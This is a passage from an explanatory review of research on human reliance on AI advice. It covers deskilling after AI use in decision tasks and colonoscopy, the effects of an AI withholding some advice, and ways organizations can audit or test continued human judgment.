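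| | First 30 decisions | Last 30, without AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the AI | 71.7% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Never had the AI | 60.2% correct | 65.1% correct |

People who had started with the AI did worse after losing it than people who had never had it. They were new to the task, so they had missed the practice that the others got rather than lost a skill. The gap was almost 5 points in the first ten decisions after they lost the AI and then narrowed. Over all 60 decisions, the people who had started with the AI still got more right, 66.8% against 62.7%.

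These participants had complete outcome feedback, so feedback alone did not make them learn the task. While they had the AI, they overruled it less and less, which was sensible given how much better it was than they were. But they also became less likely to overrule it when it was wrong. Bauer and colleagues did not ask participants how good they thought they were at the task, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they expected to do worse without the AI.

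Seeing the AI make an early error may have helped people. The AI's first prediction was wrong for 12% of those who used it. They later overruled it in 26% of decisions, compared with 20% for the others, and were more accurate after it was removed (65.4% compared with 61.4%). Only about 18 people saw this early error, so the difference in later accuracy could be due to chance.

Practicing professionals don't necessarily gain skill from using AI either. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, mainly the seniors did better for having used it, and juniors showed no average gain. A junior who judged her progress by her AI-assisted drafts would probably have overestimated it.

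#### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

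The comparison was not randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. When the study came out, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A prospective trial in Norway found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

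| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was later 36.3%, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change detectably, though the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI never raised these doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough for their skills to fade.

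Neither study collected doctors' estimates of their own detection rates, but the doctors in Poland probably had little chance of noticing a decline. They averaged about 34 examinations each without AI in the later period, so a 6-point fall would mean each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients. A doctor doesn't see the growths she misses, so unless her hospital calculates her detection rate, she could lose some of her skill and remain as confident as before.

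### Withholding some of the advice

People may also start to reject an AI that has made no mistakes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice can prevent this. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. Whenever it gave advice, the AI recommended a good option. Participants never learned whether their choices were right.

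One group got advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

| | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

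Withholding advice made the self-rated experts more willing to accept it later than they would otherwise have been. It left everyone else slightly less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. People's responses to the withheld advice depended on how competent they believed they were, and their actual accuracy had no effect.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that withholding some of the AI's advice prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it when their first answer was wrong. Experts who got advice every time accepted it in 57% of these cases early on and in 41% later. Among experts from whom the AI withheld some advice, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. The difference between the groups at the end is statistically significant, but the decline from 57% to 41% is not (p = 0.082), and the analysis covers only 182 decisions.

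The researchers suggest that repeatedly evaluating advice tires people who already trust their own judgment. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI had withheld some advice, but the researchers estimate that the difference in effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The breast radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed also dismissed marks that took time to check, but many of those marks were probably wrong, whereas the financial advice was always sound.

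Withholding advice also limits how often people can follow it. If the self-rated experts accept 53% of the advice but get it in only six out of eight decisions, they follow the AI in 40% of all decisions, barely more than the 38% when no advice is withheld. For everyone else, the share would fall from 73% to 51%.

A system that withholds advice therefore has to choose the right cases. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that looked at the person's own answer before deciding whether to advise. People using it to predict outcomes for defendants awaiting trial were more accurate than people who got advice every time, and about as accurate as the risk-assessment algorithm alone.

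### If the AI is almost always better

A skeptic could reply that as AI improves, people will have less reason to judge their own competence and should just follow the AI. If the AI in the running example were right 99% of the time, always following it would give 99 correct decisions in a hundred. Choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the AI's would give 99.65, a gain of only 0.65, compared with 13 for the 80% AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that when an AI's accuracy varies from task to task, knowing where it fails is worth less as it becomes more reliable.

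Much of the experimental evidence supports the skeptic. In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, 68% of the people who saw the AI's estimates did worse than they would have by copying the estimates every time. Bauer's participants were right 72% of the time with an AI that was right 85% of the time. Caplin and colleagues also report that an earlier analysis of the radiology experiment found no improvement from AI, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists.

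People can do better than the AI, but mostly when they start out about as good as it is. Participants who received calibration training in a study by Ma and colleagues ended up more accurate than their AI, which was right 75% of the time. But the participants' first answers were already right 78% of the time.

Even with a very accurate AI, a person has to know that she is less accurate than it is, and mistakenly thinking otherwise does more harm as the AI improves. If she ignores an AI that is right 99% of the time, she makes 34 fewer correct decisions in a hundred than she would by following it, compared with 15 fewer for the less accurate AI. But she no longer needs to know precisely how good she is, or on which cases.

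Her employer may still want her to have an accurate view of the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that pays for the AI but depends on its workers' effort. In this model, correcting workers' beliefs about a very capable AI hardly benefits the workers, but it does benefit the firm if they had overestimated the AI, and more so as the AI improves. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that underestimating the AI can also do harm. When the AI is right 65% of the time, a worker who believes it is right 70% of the time may rely on it too much, while one who believes 60% does too much by hand and misses some of the benefit.

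The skeptic also assumes that the AI is better on nearly every case and will stay that way. An AI that is better on average can still be worse in cases where people know more. At the Allegheny hotline, staff compensated for many of the faulty scores because they could read the records themselves. If they had always followed the scores, they would have passed every error on to families.

Systems can also get worse without anyone noticing. Holland and Neyedli's participants kept trusting a once-perfect assistant after it had become no better than chance, even though they saw every outcome. Bauer and colleagues point out that an AI trained on past data becomes inaccurate when the world changes. Until there is enough new data to retrain it, an organization needs people who can decide without it.

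An update that makes the AI more accurate can still make its user's decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of 80 ordinary cases but only 40% of 20 unusual ones, or 80% overall. A user who is right 65% of the time in both kinds of case learns to follow the AI in the ordinary cases and decide the unusual ones herself. She gets 72 + 13 = 85 of the 100 cases right. An update then makes the AI right 85% of the time in both kinds. If she keeps to her old rule, she now gets 68 + 13 = 81 right. Her results fall by four points even though the AI has improved by five, because what she learned about its weaknesses is out of date. Noti and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a more accurate algorithm does not always make for a better team.

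### What organizations can do

An organization could guard against these problems by auditing a sample of decisions, mixing in test cases with known answers, or having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. None of the studies here followed a workplace for months with and without one of these measures, so the case for them rests on short experiments and arithmetic.

In an audit, experts work out the right answer for a random sample of cases, including some on which nobody acted. Auditing about 30 cases would usually reveal a fall in the AI's accuracy from 80% to 60%, but detecting a fall to 75% would take about 420. Colleagues who use the same system can share the results. If 20 people use it and the organization audits one decision in ten, the organization will have 30 audited cases once each person has made 15 decisions.

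Auditing people takes much more expert time than auditing the AI, because each person needs a separate sample. Even with 100 cases, a person's measured accuracy is typically off by about 5 points. If an expert takes ten minutes per case, auditing the AI with 30 cases takes five hours, and auditing 20 people with 100 cases each takes more than 300 hours. The experts may also disagree, as the physicians who read the Nairobi notes often did.

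Telling people the results of an audit may not change what they do, since accuracy figures affected reliance in Lu and Yin's experiment but not in the one by Kovach and colleagues. An organization that pays for an audit should also measure whether reliance changes afterward.

Test cases with known answers are cheaper, since an organization can reuse them for all its staff. They work better in fields such as radiology, where old scans look like new ones, than in clinics that see patients in person. If one scan in fifty is a test, a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day spends about 2% of her time on tests and completes 100 of them in 50 working days.

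Test cases can also show whether people still check the AI. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, users may rarely get to catch a mistake, but the organization can attach wrong advice to some of the test cases. The organization would have to reveal the answers soon afterward and keep the wrong advice out of real cases. It would also have to tell users that errors are more common in the tests than in ordinary work, or they might simply rely on the AI less, as people did after He and colleagues' practice cases.

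Having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's requires no experts, but it slows every decision. Green and Chen found that people predict better this way. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that features designed to add friction reduce overreliance, although users like them less. However, the first judgment does not show whether the person or the AI was right, and in many of the experiments people who answered first still relied on the AI badly.

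Recording a first judgment is useful mainly because it makes the other measures more informative. If an audit covers 100 cases in which a person recorded her own answer first, it can fill in the four-way table of whether she, her AI, both or neither was right. She would then see how often she was right when she overruled the AI, which she can't learn from her own accuracy or the AI's. The organization could save time by asking for a first judgment in only one case in ten, chosen at random, and auditing some of those. But people might then stop thinking for themselves in the other nine.

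To keep up their skills, people could also handle some cases without the AI. In the running example, doing this for one case in twenty reduces the number of correct decisions by less than one per hundred cases. Bauer's participants had regained much of their lost skill after about 30 decisions on their own, but they learned the right answer after each one. A clinician who practices on patients whose outcomes she never learns may not improve in the same way.
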